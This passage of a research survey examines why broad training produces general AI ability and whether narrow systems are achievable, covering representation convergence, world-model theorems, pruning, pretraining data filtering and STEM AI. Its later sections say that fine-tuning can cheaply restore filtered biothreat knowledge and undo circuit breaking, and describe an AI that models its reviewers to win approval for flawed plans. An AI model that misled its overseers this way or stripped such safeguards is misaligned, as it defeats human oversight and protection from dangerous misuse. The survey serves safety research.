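More than one of these could be true, and some of them may work only in combination.

### Many tasks and few solutions

Jonathan Baxter's thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), written in the 1990s, gives a classic argument for learning related tasks together. Suppose that recognising any handwritten character requires the same knowledge of strokes and curves, plus a little knowledge of that character. In outline, a system that learns n such tasks together needs:

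examples per task ≈ a + b ÷ n

When n tasks are learned together, each takes a + b/n examples, where a is the number needed to learn what is particular to one task and b is the number needed to learn the part the tasks share. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a single task takes 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks learned together take only 200 each. A new task that uses the same shared part should then need about 100. The saving disappears if the tasks have nothing in common.

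In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that fewer representations, or ways for a network to encode its inputs, work as the number of tasks grows. This is partly a matter of logic, because any representation that works for ten tasks also works for any five of them. More boldly, they claim that the remaining representations are similar, and they expect networks with different data and objectives to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They name this model after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

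Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones differed from one another in many ways. They also compared vision networks with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly to it, and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to its caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

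Later tests have weakened the case for convergence between text and images. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that many similarity measures give wider networks higher scores by chance, and that deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. When they corrected for both effects, the trend towards a shared overall structure largely disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

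Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this remaining agreement is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so an item's "nearest neighbour" might not be very similar to it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, a vision network may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption that names the same model of car. Pairs in which both networks handled text, or both handled images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

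Agreement between text and images stayed steady only when the lists grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. They found that recent models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, though it partly continued on tests closer to next-token prediction.

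*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what networks would be converging on. The vision networks are better evidence about breadth than the comparison with text, because those that handle more tasks tend to have more similar representations. But good vision networks often have similar designs and training data, which could also explain the similarity.

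Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures may do best with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. Huh and colleagues suggest that limits on energy or computing power could make specialised systems differ more. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that such limits may instead encourage simple, general features, provided the tasks together cover the structure of the data. In both accounts, the range of tasks drives convergence.

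### Does a network generalise because it cannot memorise?

A large enough network could handle many tasks by storing a separate solution for each. Limited capacity would prevent this. The earlier regression experiment is consistent with that, since its models switched to a general method once the number of tasks passed a threshold.

But limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. In CoinRun, the larger network needed fewer levels than the smaller one before its skill carried over to new levels. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training image networks on pictures with random labels in place of the correct ones. The networks still learned to reproduce every label, so they had enough capacity to memorise the training data. Yet networks of the same size generalised well when trained on the correct labels. They did so because the data contained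 a pattern and the learning procedure tends to find patterns when they exist.

That tendency matters because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms are equally accurate on inputs they did not see in training when accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, with equal weight for each.

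Suppose each input consists of answers to three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the labels of six. The labels of the other two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four combinations are equally likely, any prediction gets one of the two labels right on average, so a clever learner does no better than random guessing. This seems to rule out general intelligence, because any algorithm that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

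The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample of possible ones. Almost all possible data have no pattern. No program can shorten more than one in a thousand strings of bits by more than ten bits each. Yet even ordinary compressors shrank Greene's news articles to less than half their size, so real data evidently come from a tiny, highly regular minority of possible data.

In a 2023 paper, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that neural networks share this preference for simplicity. They found that even language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences, and that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. A learner that favours simple patterns can therefore be general in a world that mostly contains simple patterns, without contradicting the theorem. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes a similar assumption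 by giving simple environments more weight.

Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity, which would help explain the CoinRun result. But the simplest rule that fits the data may be a shortcut. Heading right is simpler than looking for a coin, and predicting a planet's next position from its last two is simpler than working out gravity. A preference for simplicity leads to general ability only if the training data include cases where the shortcuts fail. Varied tasks rule out the shortcuts, and the preference for simplicity favours a shared mechanism over many separate solutions.

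### What distant goals require an agent to know

An agent that pursues a distant goal has to take into account the consequences of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this idea. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the true state at all times and never acts at random.

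A simple goal requires an agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the agent may have a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen, before returning to its charger. The depth n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence, which is 3 here.

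The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that this holds for every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

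|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 901.

The agent may still know little about rare events. At a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the error for an event with P = 0.01 can be as large as 0.015, so the agent's choices might not distinguish that event from one that never happens.

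### How choices reveal a world model

In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices between two goals. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.3 each time the agent pushes it, and the agent pushes it ten times, returning to the door after each push. The agent can press a red button and then try to have the door open at most k times, or press a blue button and then try to have it open more than k times.

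The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore presses the blue button when k is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to red when k is 3. Dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3, the probability that the door opens. An observer can find this probability just by asking the agent which button it would press for each k.

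An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only when the two options have similar chances. With a δ of 0.1, the agent in this example must still switch at 3. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that, for N pushes, the switching point is within √(NP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − δ)) of the average number of openings, NP. Dividing this bound by N gives the maximum error in the estimate. Each push adds two steps to the goal, and the button adds one, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. Replacing N with (n − 1) ÷ 2 gives the theorem's formula.

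The proof needs only a small family of such choices for each transition. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent can master some sets of simple tasks only by learning enough about its environment to achieve, in principle, any goal there. This supports the claim that broad training selects for shared knowledge, and shows that a well-chosen set of tasks need not be very large.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

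### Immediate goals and hidden states

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is good only at reaching a goal on the next step need not contain a world model, even if it is perfect at that task. If one button opens a door 60% of the time and another 30%, the agent needs to know only which is better, so it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 10%.

Next-token prediction also concerns the next step, but it could still produce a world model because a language model has to output probabilities, and its loss is lowest when they are correct. If a word follows 60% of the time, a model that gives it 90% has a higher average loss than one that gives it 60%. Distant goals and outcome prediction are therefore two ways to make a system learn how likely different outcomes are.

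*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the true state. The proof requires δ to be below one half, since an agent with a higher failure rate could make each choice by tossing a coin, and its choices would carry no information. The limit on the error is also looser, rising from 0.07 to 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101.

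The result for hidden states is limited to goals defined in terms of the true states, even though the agent may be unable to tell when it has reached one. In the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing a button correctly and then moving at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true environment. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, its best choices would not depend on the transition probabilities.

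In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks agents to bet on future observations. Suppose an agent is looking at a closed door. Pushing the door has a 90% chance of opening it if the agent earlier saw someone unlock it, and a 10% chance if the agent saw someone lock it. An agent that remembers what it saw can bet correctly 90% of the time, but an agent whose memory is the same in both cases makes the same bet in both, and is right only half the time if the two are equally common. Good performance therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

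Nayebi's theorems require good performance on average, not on every goal. The agent needs to remember only the distinctions that affect its bets, so what it must remember depends on its tasks. For example, it can forget a door's colour if no bet depends on it. Nayebi proves that two successful agents must have equivalent memories if they face the same bets and neither stores unnecessary distinctions. This gives some support to the idea that representations converge, but only for agents with the same tasks.

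### Knowledge of one world

None of these theorems implies that an agent can transfer its skills to another environment. An agent that could achieve any goal on a chessboard would have to contain the rules of chess, but it would not need to contain any information about Go. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers only the states and actions of the environment in which the agent is competent.

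Adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose smoke and a fire alarm always appear together in a building. An agent can plan well there without knowing which causes the other. In a building where someone has disconnected the alarm, only an agent that knows smoke causes the alarm can work out that there may be smoke even when the alarm is silent.

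The theorem also assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals, so it cannot show which objective would produce one. It applies even to a table that lists the right action for every situation and goal, because an observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table. A world model in this sense is information that the agent's choices contain, and the agent may not use it to plan.

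A realistic agent will probably know some parts of its environment much better than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no imperfect agent that ignores past events can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every depth, because small errors accumulate. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each step, it is 5% as likely to complete 300 steps. Lu and colleagues therefore test individual transitions and show that an agent can have an accurate model of the transitions its goals depend on while being wrong about the rest.

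A distant goal is not enough to make an agent's abilities broad. AlphaZero is rewarded only at the end of a game, often after dozens of moves, and it still learned nothing outside that game. Language models, by contrast, became broad by predicting one token at a time. Distant goals can force an agent to learn a great deal about its environment, but how broad its knowledge is depends on what that environment contains.

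### Is reward enough?

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that an agent could acquire all the abilities associated with intelligence by maximising reward in a rich environment, without a separate objective for each ability. For example, a squirrel that seeks as much food as possible has to see, climb, remember where it buried nuts and deal with other squirrels.

"Reward is enough" (Silver et al., 2021) argues that even a trivial reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might first learn to recognise and carry them. To collect more, it would help to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to join in and eventually run a company. The argument is plausible as a description of what the best possible pebble collector would be able to do.

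The argument in "Reward is enough" is much weaker as a prediction about training. A network with random weights might pick up a pebble by accident and learn from the reward, but it will never found a company by accident, so it cannot learn from a reward for doing so. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. Even in XLand, a simulated world far simpler than the real one, agents learned little from reward unless their tasks were at the right level of difficulty.

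Other critics doubt that one number can represent everything an agent should pursue. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that people and animals balance several conflicting goals, and that agents should represent such goals as separate rewards. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Neither objection explains why AlphaZero is narrow, since winning at chess is easy to express as a number.

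The hypothesis is also hard to test. If an agent trained on reward remains narrow, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the environment was not rich enough or the agent not powerful enough. The argument depends mostly on the environment being rich, which means that many different abilities would increase the reward. On this reading, the hypothesis is another version of the claim that breadth of tasks matters, with the environment supplying the tasks.

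### Reasoning that people have already written down

Training on text may produce broad ability because text records the results of human thought, as Levine suggested. Han and colleagues found that reasoning-heavy text helps models reason about images, which fits this explanation.

Text records how people reason, but it also covers more subjects and kinds of task than any other data researchers have used, so it is difficult to tell which of these favours general ability. Researchers could test this by training models on the same range of subjects, with and without the passages that explain how people reached their conclusions. If the explanations matter most, removing them should harm performance on new problems much more than removing the same amount of other text.

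Some useful skills do not depend on a human record, since training on cellular automata before text also helped a little with reasoning.

### Training on each task or generalising from a few

*AGI Safety from First Principles*, a 2020 report by the researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes two ways to build a system with many abilities. In the task-based approach, developers train the system on each task it will perform. In the generalisation-based approach, the system learns from some tasks and can then do others with little or no further training.

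Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a specially designed device for each use. The approach can work well when developers have plenty of data or a good simulator. It is much less practical for a job such as running a large company, because an agent cannot practise by running thousands of companies for years. Ngo expects progress on such jobs to depend on skills that carry over from other work.

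A long list of abilities is weak evidence of what an objective has selected for, because the breadth may come only from the developer's choice of tasks. If a network trained on 50 games learns a fifty-first unusually quickly, training has also produced some ability that is useful across the games.

Large language models gain abilities both by generalising and by training directly on particular skills. GPT-3 generalised when it added numbers that did not appear together in its training text. Later models are also trained extensively on mathematics and programming, so their high scores in those fields may owe more to direct training. This contrast resembles Epoch AI's distinction between a "deep" world with one underlying ability and a "contingent" world with many.

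### The argument from evolution

Humans are Ngo's main example of generalisation. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced in prehistoric environments. Their descendants do algebra and build spacecraft, although skill at algebra did not help their ancestors have more children. This shows that an objective can produce an ability it does not specify.

Humans evolved in a much richer environment than any board game. They had to find food, make tools, raise children, cooperate, and judge what others knew and wanted, in climates from deserts to the Arctic. Reproduction is a single objective, but success at it depended on many skills. A species that lived in an unchanging world and faced only one kind of problem would be a closer parallel to AlphaZero.

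Evolution also works on genes, while gradient training adjusts the network's weights directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so people have to learn much of what they know during life. This is the best case for the idea that limited capacity favours generality. However, the limit applies to what parents can pass on in their genes, not to the size of the brain that learns. AdA is a closer analogy than AlphaZero because it could still learn new tasks after training.

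Selection for reproduction does not reliably lead to broad intelligence, since it has also produced bacteria, beetles and millions of other species that cannot do algebra. In a 2012 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the further difficulty that only an intelligent species can ask how it evolved, so humans would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had appeared even if this almost never happened. Crows and octopuses are useful evidence because they evolved considerable problem-solving ability separately from humans, though neither comes close to the breadth of human intelligence.

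Much of that breadth is also recent and cultural. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but writing is only about 5,000, and algebra developed over many generations. A person who grew up alone would invent very little of this knowledge. Modern people, like language models, learn largely from what others have recorded. But the first people to work out these ideas had no such record to copy, so recorded reasoning cannot be the only possible source of general ability.

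Biologists have proposed that uncertain food supplies or complex social lives drove the evolution of human intelligence. Richens and colleagues suggest that simpler pressures could have been enough. An animal that must choose between two long routes and may die if it chooses badly cannot learn each route by trial and error. To choose well in many such situations, it needs a model of its surroundings, which it could then use for other purposes. Their theorem supports the link between choosing well and having such a model, but only evidence about our ancestors' lives could show whether human intelligence evolved this way.

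## Can a system be trained to excel in one domain and remain weak elsewhere?

AlphaZero excels at board games and can do nothing else, so for some domains the answer is clearly yes. Programming and medicine are harder cases, because nobody knows how much a general model's ability in them depends on everything else it has learned. Developers who want a narrow system can train one on a single domain from the start, remove a general model's other abilities, or leave subjects out of a general model's training data.

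### Why anyone would want a narrow system

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives several reasons why narrow systems might be safer. A programming assistant that has never learned microbiology can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A small network with one job may also be easier to understand and verify. For example, an engineer who wants to show that a network never opens a valve too far has only a few kinds of input to consider, whereas a chatbot's input can be any text. Acting independently in the world takes many skills, so a system that lacks most of them is less likely to escape human control.

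A narrow system can still be harmful. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) warns that specialised biological models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually release these models publicly, and the models are small enough to modify easily.

Narrow systems reduce risk only if people use them instead of general ones. If a narrow programming model is much worse than a general one, programmers will keep using the general one, with all its other abilities. A narrow system therefore has to be nearly as good in its own domain, or cheap enough to make up for the difference.

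### Where specialised systems lead

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best systems in any domain were general ones. This was true of programming and mathematics but not of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, where specialised programs such as AlphaFold did best.

Specialised programs still lead in protein structure prediction. Research teams compete in it every two years, and 毛 and 杨 (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a system called EnsembleFold won several first places at the seventeenth competition. EnsembleFold runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the structures they propose. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that another specialised model, ESMFold2, produced an open atlas that vastly expands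 the known range of proteins.

General models have started to predict protein structures too. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, cites a test in which these models beat the best automated methods from the competition's early years, which is much easier than winning it in 2026. Ouyang argues that they rely on biological data recalled from training. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that general coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they could not. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

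Weather forecasting also favours specialised training. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Those forecasts are a demanding benchmark, but the comparison did not include a general language model.

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary English. The OpenAI model that later began to produce groundbreaking mathematics was also first trained to predict the next token. Specialised software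 still checks many of the proofs that general models find.

Even the specialised provers depend heavily on general training. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and then learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. Michaud and colleagues note that most single-domain models are general models with further training, and give a DeepSeek prover as an example. In programming, the leading models are general ones.

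The form of the problem is a better guide to the difference than whether its answers can be checked, because a program can check a proof just as a laboratory can measure a protein's shape. Every protein problem starts with a sequence and ends with a structure, and researchers have large databases of both. A weather model turns one set of measurements into another and can train on decades of records. These models need little of the knowledge that people have put into words.

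A request for a payroll program, by contrast, is written in ordinary language and may require knowledge of tax law, databases and security. A proof may depend on an idea from a distant branch of mathematics. Self-driving cars, which Michaud and colleagues give as an example of a system that doesn't need broad training on text, belong in the same group as protein and weather prediction. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a handful of domains, and general models may overtake specialised ones at protein prediction as developers train them on more biological data.

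### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Some skills, even narrow ones, may be very hard to learn in isolation. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial task based on parity (whether a number is odd or even).

In the simplest version, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must predict whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, without being given the positions. If they are the second, fifth and seventh, the answer for 0100101 is odd, because all three contain a one.

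Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge of it doesn't lower the loss. A network that has found two of the three relevant positions still does no better than chance, since the third can always reverse the answer. Multiplication is easier because a network can lower its loss by learning part of it.

An earlier version of the task combined many parity problems, with extra "control" digits indicating which one to solve. The problems were independent, so learning one did not help with another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a network that learned five of them, starting with the most common. A simple mathematical model calibrated on one problem predicted when the network would learn the others.

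Michaud and colleagues added a hierarchy of problems. Their strings had 64 digits plus four control digits, one for each of four simple problems. Each simple problem depended on its own four positions. When all four control digits were on, the task was a composite problem, the parity of all 16 positions.

A network that can solve the four simple problems has an easy way to solve the composite one, because the total is odd whenever an odd number of the simple answers are odd. Otherwise, it has to find the right 16 positions among 64, and there are about 490 trillion possible sets. Each simple problem requires finding only four positions, for which there are about 635,000 possible sets.

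The researchers trained 40 networks on all five problems and another 40 on the composite problem alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the first group learned the composite problem, usually in under 200 million examples, and none of the second group did. Composite problems made up a fifth of the mixed training, so the networks that failed had seen at least as many of them as the networks that succeeded.

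These networks had two hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Of 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 learned the composite problem from the mixed training, and they took much longer. This suggests that the first layer of the deeper networks worked out the simple answers and the second combined them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the simple problems.

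Variety helped in CoinRun by making it harder to succeed through memorisation, whereas here it provided steps towards a skill that the networks could not otherwise reach. If real skills also depend on such steps, a developer may need broad training even to get a narrow skill.

Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. Partial knowledge helps with most real skills, so training on them alone is less likely to fail completely. The networks also needed only four closely related problems, a much narrower range than the web covers. A developer who knew exactly which simpler skills a domain required could teach only those, but nobody knows this for programming.

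### Cutting a general model down

If a skill does need broad training, developers could train a general model and then remove the abilities they don't want. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, which deletes parts of a network. They gave each neuron a score, using examples of the skill they wanted to keep:

score = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first, then briefly retrained the remaining network on the wanted skill.

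Pruning would work well if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity problems and tried to keep only one family's composite skill. Even after they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The skills were entangled, meaning they relied partly on the same neurons. The degree of entanglement varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

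Adding a sparsity penalty to the loss before pruning helped separate them:

loss = error on the wanted skill + λ × Σ ‖w_g‖, summed over every neuron g

Here ‖w_g‖ is the overall size of neuron g's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron adds to the loss unless all its weights are zero, so training shrinks the neurons that the wanted skill doesn't need. In the example Michaud and colleagues show, they could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

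They also compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small network to match the output probabilities of a larger one. When the goal was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, pruning a larger network generally gave a better trade-off between network size and number of training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning also did best for predicting Python code. The researchers deleted parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, and retrained the rest on Python. Here, plain pruning followed by retraining was more efficient than using the sparsity penalty.

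After some retraining, deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores, so this method evidently could not find a separate set of "Python neurons". Michaud and colleagues also did not test what else the smaller models could do, so the Python experiment shows how to shrink a model while keeping one skill, but not whether the model becomes narrow.

The researchers connect these difficulties to what produces general ability. If a model's breadth comes from many separate mechanisms, developers should be able to extract the ones they need, but if it comes from a single algorithm, it may be very hard to build a narrow model as strong as a general one. These possibilities resemble Epoch AI's "contingent" and "deep" worlds, and better pruning experiments could help determine which is correct.

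### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Data filtering removes material before a model can learn from it, so developers do not have to separate entangled skills afterwards. They usually want a broadly capable model that lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data they used to train language models with 6.9 billion weights. A list of keywords flagged 8.4% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.4% for a shorter final stage. The strict filter removed every flagged document. In a weaker version, a second program checked the documents flagged for the final stage and removed only about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

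The researchers tested the models on harmless questions whose answers indicate knowledge of the subject. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on the removed subject. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on unrelated text left them unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of chosen topics.

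Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in its input. The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. In-context learning gives language models much of their breadth, and it also limits how much filtering can narrow them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using supplied passages in this way, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

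Removing whole documents is also imprecise, because a page about something else may contain a few sentences on the subject being removed. GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages, for example. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They then excluded the medical tokens from the training loss, and in one version also replaced them with blanks.

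Rathi and Radford measured the effect by comparing the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had the same loss on medical text. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole documents instead of tokens, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

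Models trained with medical tokens removed can still learn to recognise medical questions and decline to answer them. After the same training in refusal, they refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used some of the removed text to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. Once every 50 steps, the weights were updated to raise the loss on medical text instead of lowering it. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens from medical papers each model needed in further training to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The table gives these counts in millions.

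| Model's weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then suppression after pretraining | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after document filtering alone. But two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what this model saw in pretraining. Suppression hardly changed loss on general text, though performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. After a longer period of further training, suppression also did no better than token filtering at keeping models from answering medical questions.

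Filtering can also make a specialised model narrower. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. These models learn by masked prediction, filling in missing amino acids. Performance on viral proteins fell, especially in the larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed.

Unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations as their size increased. Filtered models achieved only 36% of this improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. Viral and non-viral proteins therefore seem to be much easier to separate than many subjects in text. However, most of the effect came from a single family of viruses.

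Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Filtering is more durable than the alternatives that developers apply after pretraining, but on these estimates it would not stop someone who had the model's weights, the missing data and the necessary expertise. It offers more protection when the developer keeps the weights private.

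The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is effective against some unwanted abilities but can be expensive, make mistakes and reduce data quality. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two harder questions. One is whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. The other is whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

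Filtering should work best for specialised facts, which appear in relatively few documents. Planning and persuasion appear in novels, emails and history books, so no filter could remove them without removing much of the text. A model can also learn a skill without seeing every instance of it, as GPT-3 did when it solved addition problems that were missing from its training data. The better a model generalises, the less a developer can control its abilities by choosing which examples it sees.

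### Training without data about people

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would have developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. The model might help design medicines or prove theorems, but it would have learned little about people and so be less able to deceive them.

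*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why an AI's ignorance about people could be useful. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a city, and human reviewers like the plan. If the AI knows nothing about how people judge plans, their approval is good evidence that the plan will work. If it does know, it may have found a plan that appeals to reviewers but has serious faults. A bug would also be more dangerous in an AI that knew how to manipulate people.

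Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that knowledge of people is hard to keep out of a system's training. A transport system has to serve passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. Mathematics textbooks contain examples about money, trains and dice. Developers could remove these examples, but it would be harder to specify useful tasks for a system that had no idea what people wanted.

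Inspection would also have to catch indirect dangers. A model that considered only science could still design a second model without the same limits. Even if the restriction held, the model could not help with research on making AI serve human values, and its discoveries might make powerful AI easier for others to build.

Such a model might also be worse at science. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that imitating aspects of human thought may be the best way to perform some tasks, and the strongest models in mathematics learned from a vast amount of human writing. STEM AI looks most practical in fields such as protein structure, where models can learn from measurements. It would be much riskier in mathematics, because no experiment described here has shown how well a large model could do if it were trained without the rest of human writing.

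Training data can also come from computer-generated worlds. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in such a world to be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The XLand agents learned this way, and their skills were confined to XLand.

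## What limits on training objectives have been proposed for safety, and would they work?

Data filtering restricts which subjects a model learns about. Other proposals restrict what training rewards or how far training may go. Few of these limits would make a system narrow. Most are meant to remove or prevent something else, such as goals, long-term planning or further increases in ability.

### Prediction without goals

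*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. The design has two parts. A world model suggests theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses all the theories to answer questions:

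P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory), summed over every theory

An ordinary language model learns to predict what people would write, so it learns to reproduce their mistakes and attempts to persuade. Scientist AI would treat a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. The writer's motives would help explain why the sentence was written, but the system would have no reason to adopt them.

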